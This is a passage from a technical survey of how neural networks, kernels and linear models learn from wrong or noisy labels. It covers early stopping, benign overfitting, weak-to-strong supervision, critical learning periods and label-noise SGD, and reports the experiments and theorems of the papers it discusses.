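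Fine-tuned language models behaved similarly. They learned errors placed on the longest prompts much faster than a weak model's natural errors, and with random errors their accuracy often improved throughout training. In the extreme case, when the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, the recovered gap fell from around 20% to 0.2%. These results support the critics in the dispute over human ratings, at least for mistakes that a model can easily predict.

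### When a student has to stop early

A later theoretical paper, *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), explains why early stopping matters for some students and not others. It analyzes inputs that contain an easy feature, a hard feature or both. The weak model can't use hard features, so it labels inputs with an easy feature almost perfectly and guesses on the rest. The strong model, trained on these labels, can learn the hard features from inputs that contain both kinds, because almost all of those are labeled correctly.

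Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a strong student model stopped at the right time assigns every training example to its true class, including the mislabeled ones. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the student became almost perfect and then got worse as it fitted the remaining labels. They suggest, but haven't proved, that the student starts to forget the hard features as the wrong labels contribute a larger share of the gradient. The supervisor's errors here come from guessing, so about half the labels are right even on inputs with only hard features, and the wrong labels don't have the clear majority that would let the student learn them first.

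A student trained to the end still beat its supervisor with 2,000 examples, but not with 75. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) also finds that a linear student trained to convergence can beat a teacher of the same kind, and that the number of teacher-labeled examples is enough to cause this. A student can therefore beat its teacher without early stopping.

With unlimited data, however, it can become one. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study networks in which only the output weights change during training. The teacher is narrow and the student infinitely wide. The student's output after training time t is

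f_student = Σ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) cᵢeᵢ

where each eᵢ is a pattern over the inputs, cᵢ is the amount of it in the teacher's output, and ψᵢ is the speed at which the student learns it. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of a pattern with speed 1 but only 5% of one with speed 0.01. If the true function consists of fast patterns and many of the teacher's errors are slow ones, stopping here removes most of those errors. Without early stopping, every factor approaches 1 and the student reproduces the teacher exactly.

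The student cannot recover a pattern that is missing from the teacher's output. If the true function has an average squared size of 1, the student's squared error is at least the square of the teacher's squared error. For example, if the teacher's squared error is 0.1, the student's is at least 0.01. Oliveira and Paquette derive this from formulas that approximate the random networks, and their simulations match the formulas closely.

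A supervisor's accuracy alone isn't enough to predict what a student will learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a linear student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the others. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with an error of either 3 or 6. They also cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, as evidence that a student's gain depends on how well the supervisor's knowledge complements its own.

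### Two questions about a set of wrong labels

These cases suggest that a network is likely to learn labeling errors early if it can predict them from the input and if the wrong label is the most common one in some region of similar inputs.

| Errors | Predictable from the input? | Most common label in some region? | Typical course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips of 20% of labels | No | No | True classes first, wrong labels later |
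| A few whales labeled "fish" | Partly | No | Early stopping usually works |
| Most whales labeled "fish" | Yes | Yes | Wrong labels from the start |
| An airplane over the sea labeled "ship" | Yes | Yes, since most similar pictures show real ships | Wrong label early, though a later network may reject it |
| A weaker model's errors | Yes, if the student can represent them | In some regions | Accuracy often rises, then falls |

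The second question concerns all the labels in a region, including the correct ones. The mislabeled airplane is easy to learn because thousands of correctly labeled ships surround it. The regions also depend on the network and can change during training, as it learns to separate airplanes over water from ships.

To apply the test, one can set aside a random sample of the training data, check its labels carefully, and train the network on the rest. If the network predicts the sample's wrong labels more often than its ordinary mistakes would explain, the labeling errors are predictable. Grouping the sample by the network's internal features then shows whether a wrong label is the most common one in any group. A rare subclass may need a larger sample, since it can be entirely mislabeled even when the overall error rate is as low as 2.7%.

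The checked labels are needed to tell whether the student is more accurate than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct a case in which the same inputs, supervisor labels and student predictions are compatible with two different sets of true values. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one set and 3 lower under the other, and no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two.

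## Cats, dogs and randomly labeled cars: when fitting the noise does no harm

A network can learn to call whales "fish" as a pattern, but it can fit random labels only by memorizing each one. In several of the experiments so far, accuracy fell as networks memorized random labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found that large, deep image classifiers can memorize every random label with almost no loss of accuracy. They also exactly solved a simpler model that shows when fitting noise late in training does harm.

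### Six architectures on the same images

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on 7,000 CIFAR-10 images: 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars. They gave the cats and dogs their true labels, but labeled each car "cat" or "dog" by a coin flip and kept that label throughout training. Neither label is correct for a car, so the car labels carry no information about cats and dogs.

They tracked two errors during training. The test error was the share of 2,000 new cats and dogs that the network misclassified. The memorization error was the share of training cars whose assigned label the network didn't predict. The memorization error starts near 50% and reaches zero when the network has fitted every car.

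The six architectures each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 trained parameters per image. The simplest had fixed random image filters, so training adjusted only its output weights. A two-layer network trained its filters as well. The other four were deeper. Two were convolutional networks with four and six layers, and two were residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a block's input past its convolutions. The trainable networks ran for 1,500 epochs with squared loss and a constant learning rate, and the results are averages over about 30 random starting points.

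In the network with fixed filters and the two-layer network, test error fell and then rose as they fitted the cars. In the larger deep networks, test error was lowest after the memorization error had reached zero, and it hardly rose afterward.

Architectures with the same number of parameters per image behaved differently, so a parameter count can't predict whether late training does harm. Among the deep networks, only the larger ones were unharmed, which is the opposite of what the capacity view predicts. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the count for the simplest network leaves out its fixed filters.

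The deep networks went on fitting the cars after they had learned to tell most cats from dogs, so the cars probably supplied much of the gradient at that stage, though Boncoraglio and Zdeborová didn't measure their share. If so, random labels can supply much of the gradient late in training without making the classifier worse.

They also varied the training conditions:

| Change | Result in the larger deep networks |
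|---|---|
| Random labels on cats and dogs instead of cars | Lowest test error still came after fitting all the random labels, though some networks then got visibly worse |
| The same, with cross-entropy and randomly cropped and flipped images | Test error stayed close to its lowest value |
| Cars again, with cross-entropy and cropped and flipped images, for up to 2,000 epochs | Test error leveled off near its lowest value in all five architectures |
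| Different optimizers, learning rates and batch sizes | Final test error stayed closer to its lowest value than in the smaller or shallower networks |
| 1,536 to 9,216 images, or up to 80% random labels (one residual network) | Test error leveled off near its lowest value, but that value varied a lot |

The first control matters most because a network might limit the damage from randomly labeled cars by keeping them apart from the animals. It can't do this when the random labels are on cats and dogs, even though only half of those labels are wrong.

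The last row shows that random labels can still harm a classifier by leaving it fewer correct labels to learn from, but late training does not add to that harm.

The claim is also limited to two-class image problems and finite training. The networks classified every car as labeled, but their training loss was still falling when training stopped, so they hadn't matched the labels exactly. Baygorrea and Gomes's network got worse late in training, but it had only two hidden layers and ten classes, so it doesn't contradict these results.

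### A kernel with a shared part and a private part

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová then asked whether fitting random labels completely can ever be the best policy. In their theoretical model, the inputs are random points in d dimensions, all at the same distance from the origin. The rule to be learned uses a hidden direction to divide these points into two classes. A fraction ε of the training labels are assigned by coin flip, and the rest follow the rule.

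The learner is a kernel method, which scores a new input x by its similarity to the training inputs:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

The kernel k is a fixed measure of similarity, and training adjusts only the coefficients aᵢ, one for each example. Under squared loss, they change at the rate

da/dt = y − Ka

where y lists the training labels and K contains the similarities between all pairs of training inputs. The coefficients stop changing when Ka = y, and at that point the model fits every label. All the kernels in the analysis get there eventually, so they have the same capacity to fit noise. They differ in what they predict for new inputs.

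Each kernel depends only on the overlap r = x·x′/d. An input has an overlap of 1 with itself, but in high dimensions two different inputs are almost perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. Near zero, a smooth kernel is almost a straight line, k(0) + k′(0)r. The constant k(0) turns out not to affect the errors, which leaves

K ≈ A·C + B·I

Here C contains the overlaps between training inputs, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two parts have strengths A = k′(0) and B = k(1) − k(0) − k′(0).

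The first part, A·C, learns the rule. Changing one example's coefficient shifts the score of every input that overlaps with that example, so what this part learns carries over to new inputs. The second part, B·I, fits the exceptions. It adds Baᵢ to the score of training example i and nothing to any other score, including that of a new input.

The outcome depends on the ratio b = B/A. For example, the Gaussian kernel is k(r) = e^(−η(1 − r)), where a larger η makes similarity fall faster with distance. Its ratio is (e^η − 1 − η)/η, which is about 0.72 for η = 1 and 2.2 for η = 2. A kernel that treats fewer inputs as similar can fit exceptions more easily.

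### Three regimes

The critical value of the ratio is

b_c = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The quantity b_c is the variation in the labels that a linear score can't explain, divided by the variation it can. With 20% random labels, a linear score can explain about 41% of the variation, so b_c is 0.59/0.41, or about 1.45. Some variation would remain unexplained even without random labels, because the labels jump between −1 and 1 while a linear score changes gradually.

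Training inputs vary more in some directions than in others. If s is the amount of variation in a direction, the fraction of the labels' pattern in that direction that the rule-learning part has absorbed by time t (in suitable units) is

s/(s + b) × (1 − e^(−(s + b)t))

The model learns directions with small s last. Even after unlimited training, the fraction never exceeds s/(s + b), because the exception-fitting part fits the rest. This part therefore acts like a penalty on large weights, although the model still fits all its training labels.

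Whether the last directions are worth learning depends on how much they add to the variance of the predictions for each unit of agreement with the rule. At the end of training, this cost is proportional to (s + b_c)/(s + b). The table gives its value for one weak and one strong direction with 20% random labels:

| Ratio b | Cost in a weak direction (s = 0.1) | Cost in a strong direction (s = 3) | Test error during training |
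|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | Falls, then rises |
| 1.45 (critical) | 1.0 | 1.0 | Falls to the end and reaches the lowest value of any kernel |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Falls to the end, but stays above the lowest possible value |

Below the critical ratio, fitting the weak directions does the most harm, and the model learns them last, so late training eventually increases the error. Above the critical ratio, fitting them does the least harm and training helps to the end, but the part of the model that fits exceptions also fits too much of the rule. At the critical ratio, the fully trained model has lower error than any other kernel in the family, no matter when that kernel's training stops. Stopping early to avoid fitting the noise would only increase the error here.

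The boundary between the regimes depends on the noise, but not on the number of examples per dimension or the size of the starting coefficients. A kernel with b = 1.9 benefits from early stopping only when more than about 26% of the labels are random, and even then Boncoraglio and Zdeborová map gains of a few tenths of a percentage point. Even with no random labels, b_c is 0.57, so a kernel with a lower ratio still gets worse late in training.

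For kernels below the critical ratio, adding an explicit penalty of A(b_c − b) reduces the error to its lowest possible value. Early stopping always leaves the error slightly higher.

Gaussian kernels behaved similarly on real images of cats, dogs and randomly labeled cars. Only some values of η required early stopping. The table's last row suggests that a kernel could avoid getting worse late in training without being among the most accurate.

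### What the kernel model leaves open

The critical kernel's path through training looks much like that of the large, deep networks, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová don't claim that the networks learn such a kernel. Unlike a kernel, whose measure of similarity is fixed in advance, a deep network develops its own as it trains, and the theory doesn't explain why depth and size would lead to a favorable measure.

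The critical ratio also rises steeply with the noise, from 0.94 with 10% random labels to 38 with 80%. The residual network showed little harm late in training across this range. If the kernel picture applies to it, its ratio either adjusts to the noise or stays well above the critical value. In the second case, stopping early wouldn't help, but the network would be less accurate than it could be. Measuring the similarities that trained networks assign to their inputs might distinguish between these explanations.

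The theory also assumes that the random labels are independent of the inputs, so it does not show that errors like the mislabeled whales are harmless. A network can learn those errors through the same shared part that learns the rule.

### Linear classifiers with room for every wrong label

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits all its training labels, including wrong ones, and still predicts new examples well. Chatterji and Long proved that it occurs in maximum-margin linear classifiers, even when an opponent chooses which labels to flip.

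The theorem needs many dimensions. Suppose there are n examples in d dimensions, with a scatter of about 1 in each dimension and class centers at a distance ‖μ‖ from the origin. Leaving out constants and a small probability of failure, the conditions are:

- d is at least n² log n.
- d is at least n‖μ‖².
- ‖μ‖² is at least log n.

The bound on the error is useful only if ‖μ‖⁴ is also much larger than d. With 100 examples in a million dimensions, ‖μ‖² must therefore be well above 1,000 but no more than 10,000. If ‖μ‖² is 10,000 and the number of dimensions grows to 100 million, the bound no longer guarantees anything, because the irrelevant dimensions obscure the difference between the classes.

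Having many dimensions helps by making the examples nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular and equally long, a step on one example wouldn't change the score of any other, and all the losses would fall at the same rate. When they are nearly perpendicular, an example with a larger loss gets a larger update, and the others interfere too little to stop its loss from falling toward theirs. The losses therefore stay within a constant factor of one another at every step of training, not just at the final boundary.

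Under the exponential loss, this means the wrong labels never have more than a quarter of the total gradient weight if the opponent flips few enough labels. Liu and colleagues' simulation had only twice as many dimensions as examples, and their image classifier was not linear, so neither met these conditions. The wrong labels' share of the gradient grew in their classifier, which is common but not a general property of gradient descent.

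The irrelevant dimensions serve the same purpose here as the exception-fitting part of the kernel. The classifier can be accurate without staying close to the ideal boundary. Chatterji and Long compare this to a vote among 100 experts who are each right three-quarters of the time. Even if 25 votes are reversed, the majority is still right more than 95% of the time.

The conditions are probably stricter than necessary. In simulations with 100 examples and 10% of labels flipped, Chatterji and Long used at most 3,000 dimensions, far fewer than n² log n (about 46,000). The classifier fitted every training label, and its test error still approached the unavoidable 10% when the number of relevant dimensions grew slightly faster than √d. When that number stayed fixed, adding irrelevant dimensions eventually raised the error.

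Their theorem is weaker than Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's in that it proves the fully trained classifier is good but doesn't compare it with the same classifier earlier in training.

### Shallow networks that unlearn the pattern

Both of these guarantees are for models with fixed features. Theories of networks that learn their own features have reached the opposite conclusion, including Han and colleagues' two-stage theorem. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyze a network with m hidden neurons:

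f(x) = (1/m) Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x)

The vectors wᵢ determine which direction each neuron responds to, σ is a nonlinear function, and the aᵢ are output weights. The network learns a numerical response that depends on the input's position along one hidden direction, plus random noise. This is noise in real-valued data, and not flipped class labels. Training is gradient descent with infinitely small steps on squared loss. If the output weights start small, it has three phases:

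| Training time | What the network does | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a constant | Its neurons turn toward the hidden direction | Falls together with training error |
| From there to about m | It slowly reduces its training error | Roughly constant |
| About m and beyond | It fits the noise, and its neurons turn away from the hidden direction | Rises |

The output weights control this timing. Their average size must reach about √m for the network to fit the noise, and they grow slowly from a value that doesn't depend on m, so the network can't overfit much at first. Once the weights are large enough, the network can fit the noise using neurons that point in almost any direction, and the neurons' alignment with the hidden direction shrinks to about 1/√m. The final test error matches that of a kernel method with fixed features, so the network has lost the advantage of learning the direction.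 Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning" and conclude that the best time to stop is the end of the first phase.

If the output weights instead start at around √m, the network largely skips the feature-learning phase and generalizes poorly. This supports the dynamics view, because the same network trained on the same data does well or badly depending on where it starts and when training stops.

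These results come from a method in theoretical physics that is exact for a simplified version of the network. Simulations of real two-layer networks agree closely with its predictions. For the original network, Montanari and Urbani rigorously prove only that it can't overfit substantially before a time of about m^(1/4).

The analysis is compatible with the image experiments, since Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's two-layer network also got worse. It raises the possibility that harm comes later in larger networks. Overfitting starts later in wider networks if the dataset grows in proportion to their width, so an experiment might end too soon to detect it. But in Montanari and Urbani's model, the harm occurs while the network is fitting the noise, and the deep image classifiers had already fitted all the cars. Harm could still appear as their training loss falls further, although none appeared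 in up to 2,000 epochs of training.

### Late overfitting without wrong labels

Language models can also get worse when they train repeatedly on the same data. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. For models with 85 million parameters, the loss on new text was lowest after 14 epochs on the smallest dataset and 9 on the largest, then rose while the training loss kept falling.

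Larger models reached this point sooner. On 100 million tokens, the best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew from 11 million to 680 million parameters, although the larger models generally had a lower loss at their best point. This seems to conflict with Montanari and Urbani, whose larger networks overfit later, but their dataset grows with the network, while the text here stayed the same size.

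The conflict with the image classifiers may also be smaller than it looks. Yang and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which Wu and colleagues showed can rise through overconfidence alone. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová counted misclassified images, so their classifiers could have become overconfident without any increase in test error.

To explain the late rise, Yang and colleagues analyze a linear model whose inputs pass through a fixed set of random features. When the model has exactly as many parameters as training examples, one part of its expected test loss eventually grows like the square root of the training time, even if every label is correct. That part depends on which random features the model has, so averaging the predictions of E models with different features divides that part by E. When the numbers of parameters and examples differ, the growth eventually stops.

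As the theory predicts, averaging four of the language models reduced the late rise and made the best stopping time later. It also gave a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than that of a single model twice as wide trained with the same amount of computation (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms).

The theory's main stopping rules assume noiseless data, and label noise is only an extension. So when a model trained on noisy labels gets worse late in training, the wrong labels may not be the cause. Checking this requires a control with clean labels, like Baygorrea and Gomes's.

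### A rule hidden behind memorized answers

The arithmetic experiments in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* also tested how network size affects the harm from noise. The main task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, like hours on a clock. The networks had one hidden layer with 17 to 4,097 neurons and trained for 200,000 epochs on data in which some of the answers were wrong.

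As the networks became wider, their test error rose to a peak near the size at which they could just fit all the training answers, then fell again. Researchers call this pattern double descent. Beyond the peak, larger networks generally predicted new sums better, even though they had fitted every wrong answer. Stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, moved the peak to larger networks. For two of the nonlinear functions tested in the hidden layer, accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain size.

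This agrees with the finding that label noise harms larger image classifiers less. But that finding comes from comparing networks of different sizes at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether any of them would have done better if training had stopped earlier.

When 80% of the answers were wrong, the networks predicted new sums poorly, but their weights still contained the correct rule. Addition modulo 113 works like adding angles on a circle, and networks that learn it develop weights that rise and fall in waves across the 113 numbers. For each neuron, the researchers kept only the strongest frequency in its output weights and the matching frequency in its input weights. The filtered network was almost perfect on new sums. The removed frequencies were mostly fitting the wrong answers.

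The pattern survives in these networks, but the memorized answers mask it. This differs from feature unlearning in Montanari and Urbani's network, where the neurons lose the pattern as they fit the noise. Removing whole neurons recovered much less accuracy than filtering, because the rule and the memorized answers are spread over many of the same neurons. Filtering requires knowing in advance that the rule takes the form of waves, so it can't directly repair an image classifier.

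## Random labels first, correct labels afterwards

In most of the experiments so far, wrong labels stayed in the training data to the end, so they could have done their harm at any time. If they did most of it late, a network trained on them only at the start should recover after training on correct ones. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained image classifiers on entirely random labels and then switched to the true ones. With plain SGD, the networks fit every true label after the switch, but their test accuracy was up to 40 percentage points lower than that of networks trained only on the true labels.

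### Perfect training accuracy, poor test accuracy

Shengchao Liu and colleagues used four architectures and four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They made several copies of every training image, blanked a random share of the pixels in each copy, and gave each copy its own random label. They trained each network on these copies with plain SGD until it fitted them, then trained it on the original images with their true labels, for up to 350 epochs on the CIFAR datasets.

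"Plain" here means without three common additions: a penalty on large weights, data augmentation (randomly cropping and flipping the training images) and momentum (adding part of the previous step to each new one). The researchers also tried the second stage with these additions. The table gives average test accuracy for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| Training on true labels | From a random start | After random labels | Difference (points) |
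|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every case. With plain SGD, the same network fitted the same true labels but reached either 85% or 56% test accuracy, depending on its starting weights. This difference is strong evidence for the dynamics view. It also contradicts the claim that wrong labels always do most of their damage late in training, because the second stage had no wrong labels.

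Plain SGD changed the damaged network very little. The distance between the weights at the start and end of the second stage, divided by the norm of the final weights, was 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 after random labels. Once a network fits every label, its gradient almost vanishes, so training stops at a solution near where it started.

With all three additions, the distance was 12.4 times the length of the final weights. The final weights must therefore have been less than a tenth as long as the damaged ones, so training had shrunk most of the old weights away. Momentum probably worked differently. At the usual setting of 0.9, it speeds up movement in a steady direction about tenfold, much as a higher learning rate would. The researchers kept the learning-rate schedule fixed and acknowledge that an unusual schedule might also free plain SGD from a bad start.

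### Why some linear models forget their start

Random labels at the start can't do lasting damage to a linear model whose loss is convex and has a single lowest point, θ*. With squared loss, gradient descent gives

θ_t − θ* = (I − ηH)^t (θ₀ − θ*)

where θ₀ is the starting point, η the step size and H the curvature of the loss. If η is small enough, every step brings the model closer to θ* in every direction, and the effect of the start fades to nothing. Cross-entropy behaves similarly when it has a single minimum. With message 10 mislabeled, the one-parameter spam filter ends near w = 0.47 whether it starts at −5 or at 5.

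The argument fails if the model has more parameters than training examples. The loss is then flat in some directions, and gradient descent never corrects an error along them. Suppose a model gives an input (x₁, x₂) the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only correct training example is (1, 1) with a target of 2. Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at (1, 1).

If the model first trains on a copy of the example with its second feature blanked, (1, 0), and a wrong target of −3, the weights go to (−3, 0). Training on the correct example then raises both weights by 2.5, to (−0.5, 2.5). The model now fits the correct example perfectly, but it gives the input (1, 0) a score of −0.5 instead of the 1 it would give without the wrong start, which in a classifier would mean the wrong class.

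This result depends on the blanked copy. If the wrong target had been on (1, 1) itself, the wrong and correct targets would have moved the weights along the same line, and the weights would still have ended at (1, 1). In a linear model with squared loss, early wrong labels affect the final weights only if the early inputs move the weights in directions that the later inputs don't constrain. In a network, early wrong labels can have a lasting effect even if the inputs stay the same, because they also change the network's features and many different solutions fit the data.

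The example also shows how a weight penalty helps. The weights (−0.5, 2.5) are the good solution (1, 1) plus a leftover (−1.5, 1.5) that the correct example does not constrain. A penalty shrinks this leftover at every step. With the settings Shengchao Liu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each step multiplies it by about 0.99995, so the first 150 epochs would reduce it to about 5% of its original size.

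### What random labels leave in the features

Training on random labels can also speed up later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) first trained networks on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. These networks often learned the second set faster than new networks did, even after the researchers had rescaled the weights to their original length.

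The speedup occurs because the first layer adapts to the images regardless of their labels. Maennel and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs, the first-layer weights come to vary along the same main directions as the inputs. They then drew new first-layer weights for a small network at random, with the same pattern of variation, and recovered almost all of the speedup.

In other settings, the random labels slowed later training. Many units in the later layers became inactive soon after the switch to real labels, which left the network with less usable capacity. Wider layers reduced this problem. In the paper's opening examples, pretraining on random labels lowered the final test accuracy on real labels whether it sped up training or slowed it down.

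Partly wrong labels can do more lasting harm than completely uninformative ones. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 700 epochs with a fixed fraction of the data intact, then for 800 epochs on the full, correct dataset. After the first stage, they measured how useful the network's features were by training a new final layer on correct labels.

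When the features were nearly useless, giving about 30% accuracy, the network recovered almost completely in the second stage. When they were mediocre, giving about 60%, the final accuracy was clearly lower. Igl and colleagues suggest that a network replaces useless features but keeps those that work reasonably well. They trained with momentum and a weight penalty, so these don't always repair early damage. The same additions may have worked so well for Shengchao Liu and colleagues partly because the early labels were completely random.

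In another experiment, Igl and colleagues started with every label wrong, corrected the labels gradually over 1,000 epochs, and trained for 1,500 more epochs with all labels correct. Training accuracy was nearly normal, but test accuracy stayed lower. They then trained a new network to copy the first network's predictions on the training images, without using the true labels. The new network reached normal test accuracy, so the first network's predictions on the training images were good enough to learn from. The problem lay in the features it used to produce them.

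### Blurred, inverted and relabeled images

A critical learning period is an early stretch of training in which a temporary defect does permanent harm. The term comes from biology. For example, a kitten with one eye covered early in life may never see normally with that eye. Achille and colleagues blurred a network's training images from the beginning. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times the normal level, even after another 160 epochs on sharp images.

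Other defects did less damage:

| Early defect | Lasting harm |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe |
| Images replaced by random static | Milder than blur |
| Images turned upside down | Almost none |
| Permuted output labels | Almost none |

Static did less harm than blur, even though static contains no information about the real images and blur preserves some. This matches Igl and colleagues' finding about mediocre features. A network trained on blurred images learns coarse features that still work on sharp ones, and it may never learn the fine detail. Achille and colleagues estimated how strongly the predictions depended on each layer. Normally the middle layers mattered most, but blur shifted the dependence toward the last layers, and if the blur ended too late, the middle layers never regained their usual importance. Turning the images upside down had no such effect, since it keeps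 all the detail.

The result for permuted labels is weaker evidence about label corruption than it seems. Achille and colleagues report it only briefly and describe the permutation as a change to the network's last layer, which suggests that they renamed whole classes, so that, for example, every cat became a "truck". A network can learn good features for cats under any name, and it only has to reconnect its outputs when the correct names return. In Shengchao Liu and colleagues' experiment, each copy of an image had its own random label, so there were no consistent classes to learn. Even if Achille and colleagues shuffled labels from image to image, the recovery would be unsurprising, because they used a weight penalty and data augmentation.

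*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* reproduced the harm from early blur on CIFAR-10, with accuracy about one percentage point lower overall. The learning rate in that replication falls by 3% per epoch, so the 160 clean epochs that follow 100 blurred ones have less than 5% of the total step size they would have had at the start of training. This probably explains why restarting the learning rate repairs most of the harm. Restarting at a higher rate worked better.

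Achille and colleagues also found a critical period at a constant learning rate, but that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, so small weight updates may partly explain this critical period too.

The replication also tested training first on only 1,000 images, with no blur or wrong labels. This did more lasting harm than blur, but restarting the learning rate removed the harm entirely. A network can therefore get stuck after first fitting too little data, even if none of that data is corrupted.

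### The role of depth

Achille and colleagues found that early blur did more harm in deeper networks. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) found a similar effect in much simpler models. A deep linear network multiplies its input by a product of matrices, W = W_D ⋯ W₁. If the matrices are large enough, this product can represent the same functions as a single matrix, so adding depth changes only the path that training takes.

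The task was to fill in a 100 × 100 table from 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. The true table had rank 5, meaning it was the sum of five tables, each formed by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. The networks first trained on values from a different table, of rank 10, at the same 2,000 positions, and then on the correct values for 30,000 epochs. This is close to label corruption because only the targets changed between the two stages.

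With a single matrix, the wrong values had no lasting effect, but only because such a model never adjusts the missing entries. With two matrices, longer training on the wrong values led to larger errors in the missing entries. With three, the error rose even more relative to its normal level, which was close to zero.

In a network of depth D, the strength σ of a pattern changes at a rate proportional to

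D σ^(2 − 2/D)

At depth 1, the speed at which a pattern changes doesn't depend on its strength, σ. At depth 2, a pattern with a strength of 1 changes 10 times as fast as one with a strength of 0.1 under the same gradient, and at depth 3 it changes 22 times as fast. A deep network therefore adapts the patterns it already has faster than it develops new ones. If the old patterns can be adjusted to fit the new values, the network may never find the simpler solution.

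The harm disappeared when Kleinman and colleagues gave the network 3,000 or 4,000 entries. A table of rank 10 has 1,900 free numbers, so 2,000 entries barely determine it, and a network left with ten patterns can nearly fit them with a wrong table. With 4,000 entries, there is much less room for this. As in the two-parameter example, early errors last only where more than one solution fits the later data.

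### Repairing the damage with fresh wrong labels

Adding label noise later in training can also undo the damage from starting with random labels. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, trained an 18-layer network on random CIFAR-10 labels and then on the true ones, which left it with 48% test accuracy. They then continued training, randomly flipping each label in the mini-batch with probability 0.2 and drawing new flips at every step. Without a weight penalty or data augmentation, the network's accuracy came within 1 percentage point of that from ordinary training from a random start. A second network, which had reached 76% accuracy through full-batch training, recovered completely.

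So late training with a fifth of the labels wrong repaired damage that training on correct labels alone had not. Unlike in the earlier cases of label corruption, these wrong labels kept changing.

Suppose 20% of labels are wrong and training lasts 100 epochs. If the errors are fixed, a mislabeled cat image is labeled "dog" all 100 times, and the network can memorize that label. If the errors are redrawn every epoch, each cat image is labeled "cat" about 80 times and something else about 20 times, so no image has a consistent wrong label to memorize. With two classes, the pushes from correct and flipped labels balance once the network gives the true class a probability of 80%, as in the two-cluster model, so the flipped labels do no lasting harm.

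The pushes still move the network at each step, which is how it escapes. With fixed labels, a network that fits every example has almost no gradient on any mini-batch, so SGD leaves it where it is. Redrawn labels keep shaking it, and this has a systematic effect that a model with two weights can illustrate. Let its output be ab and the correct target 1. The pairs (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) both fit perfectly. If r is the difference between the output and the current label, a gradient step changes the weights to a − ηrb and b − ηra, and therefore

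new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

With the correct label, r is 0 at both solutions and the weights don't change. If the label jumps at random between 0 and 2, r is typically about 1 in size, and the imbalance between the weights shrinks whether r is positive or negative. With η = 0.01, the imbalance halves within about 7,000 steps, so the model drifts from (4, 0.25) toward (1, 1). The loss is flatter there. Its total curvature, a² + b², is 2 instead of about 16, so small changes in the weights affect the output less.

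Damian and colleagues prove a general version of this drift. SGD with redrawn label noise approaches a point where the gradient of L + λR is nearly zero. Here L is the training loss, and for small steps R is about a quarter of its total curvature. The strength of the effect is

λ = ησ²/B

where σ² is the variance of the label noise and B the batch size. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a flatter solution is more accurate, but in their experiments test accuracy rose as the curvature fell.

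Two later papers connect the noise more directly to what a network learns. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that redrawn noise makes the second-layer weights oscillate, which gradually shrinks the first layer. As in the two-weight model, this can erase much of the starting point. The first-layer weights then turn toward the true solution. The proof has gaps, since it replaces the noise with a simpler random process to show that the weights become very small, and it omits noise from the final stage. On CIFAR-10, redrawn flips raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network trained from an ordinary random start by about 1.5 percentage points.

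Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, also study inputs with one patch of signal and one of random static. They assume that all the original labels are correct but the signal is weak. Ordinary gradient descent then fits the training set by memorizing the static, and its test error is at least 24%. If each original label is instead flipped with a small probability at each step, the memorized static only fluctuates around a constant level, because each flip partly undoes what the network has memorized about that example. The learned signal keeps growing because all the examples share it, and test error becomes very small when the dimension is much larger than the square of the number of examples. However, the training loss never approaches zero. In their simulation with 200 examples and a 10% flip rate, it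 stayed around 0.5.

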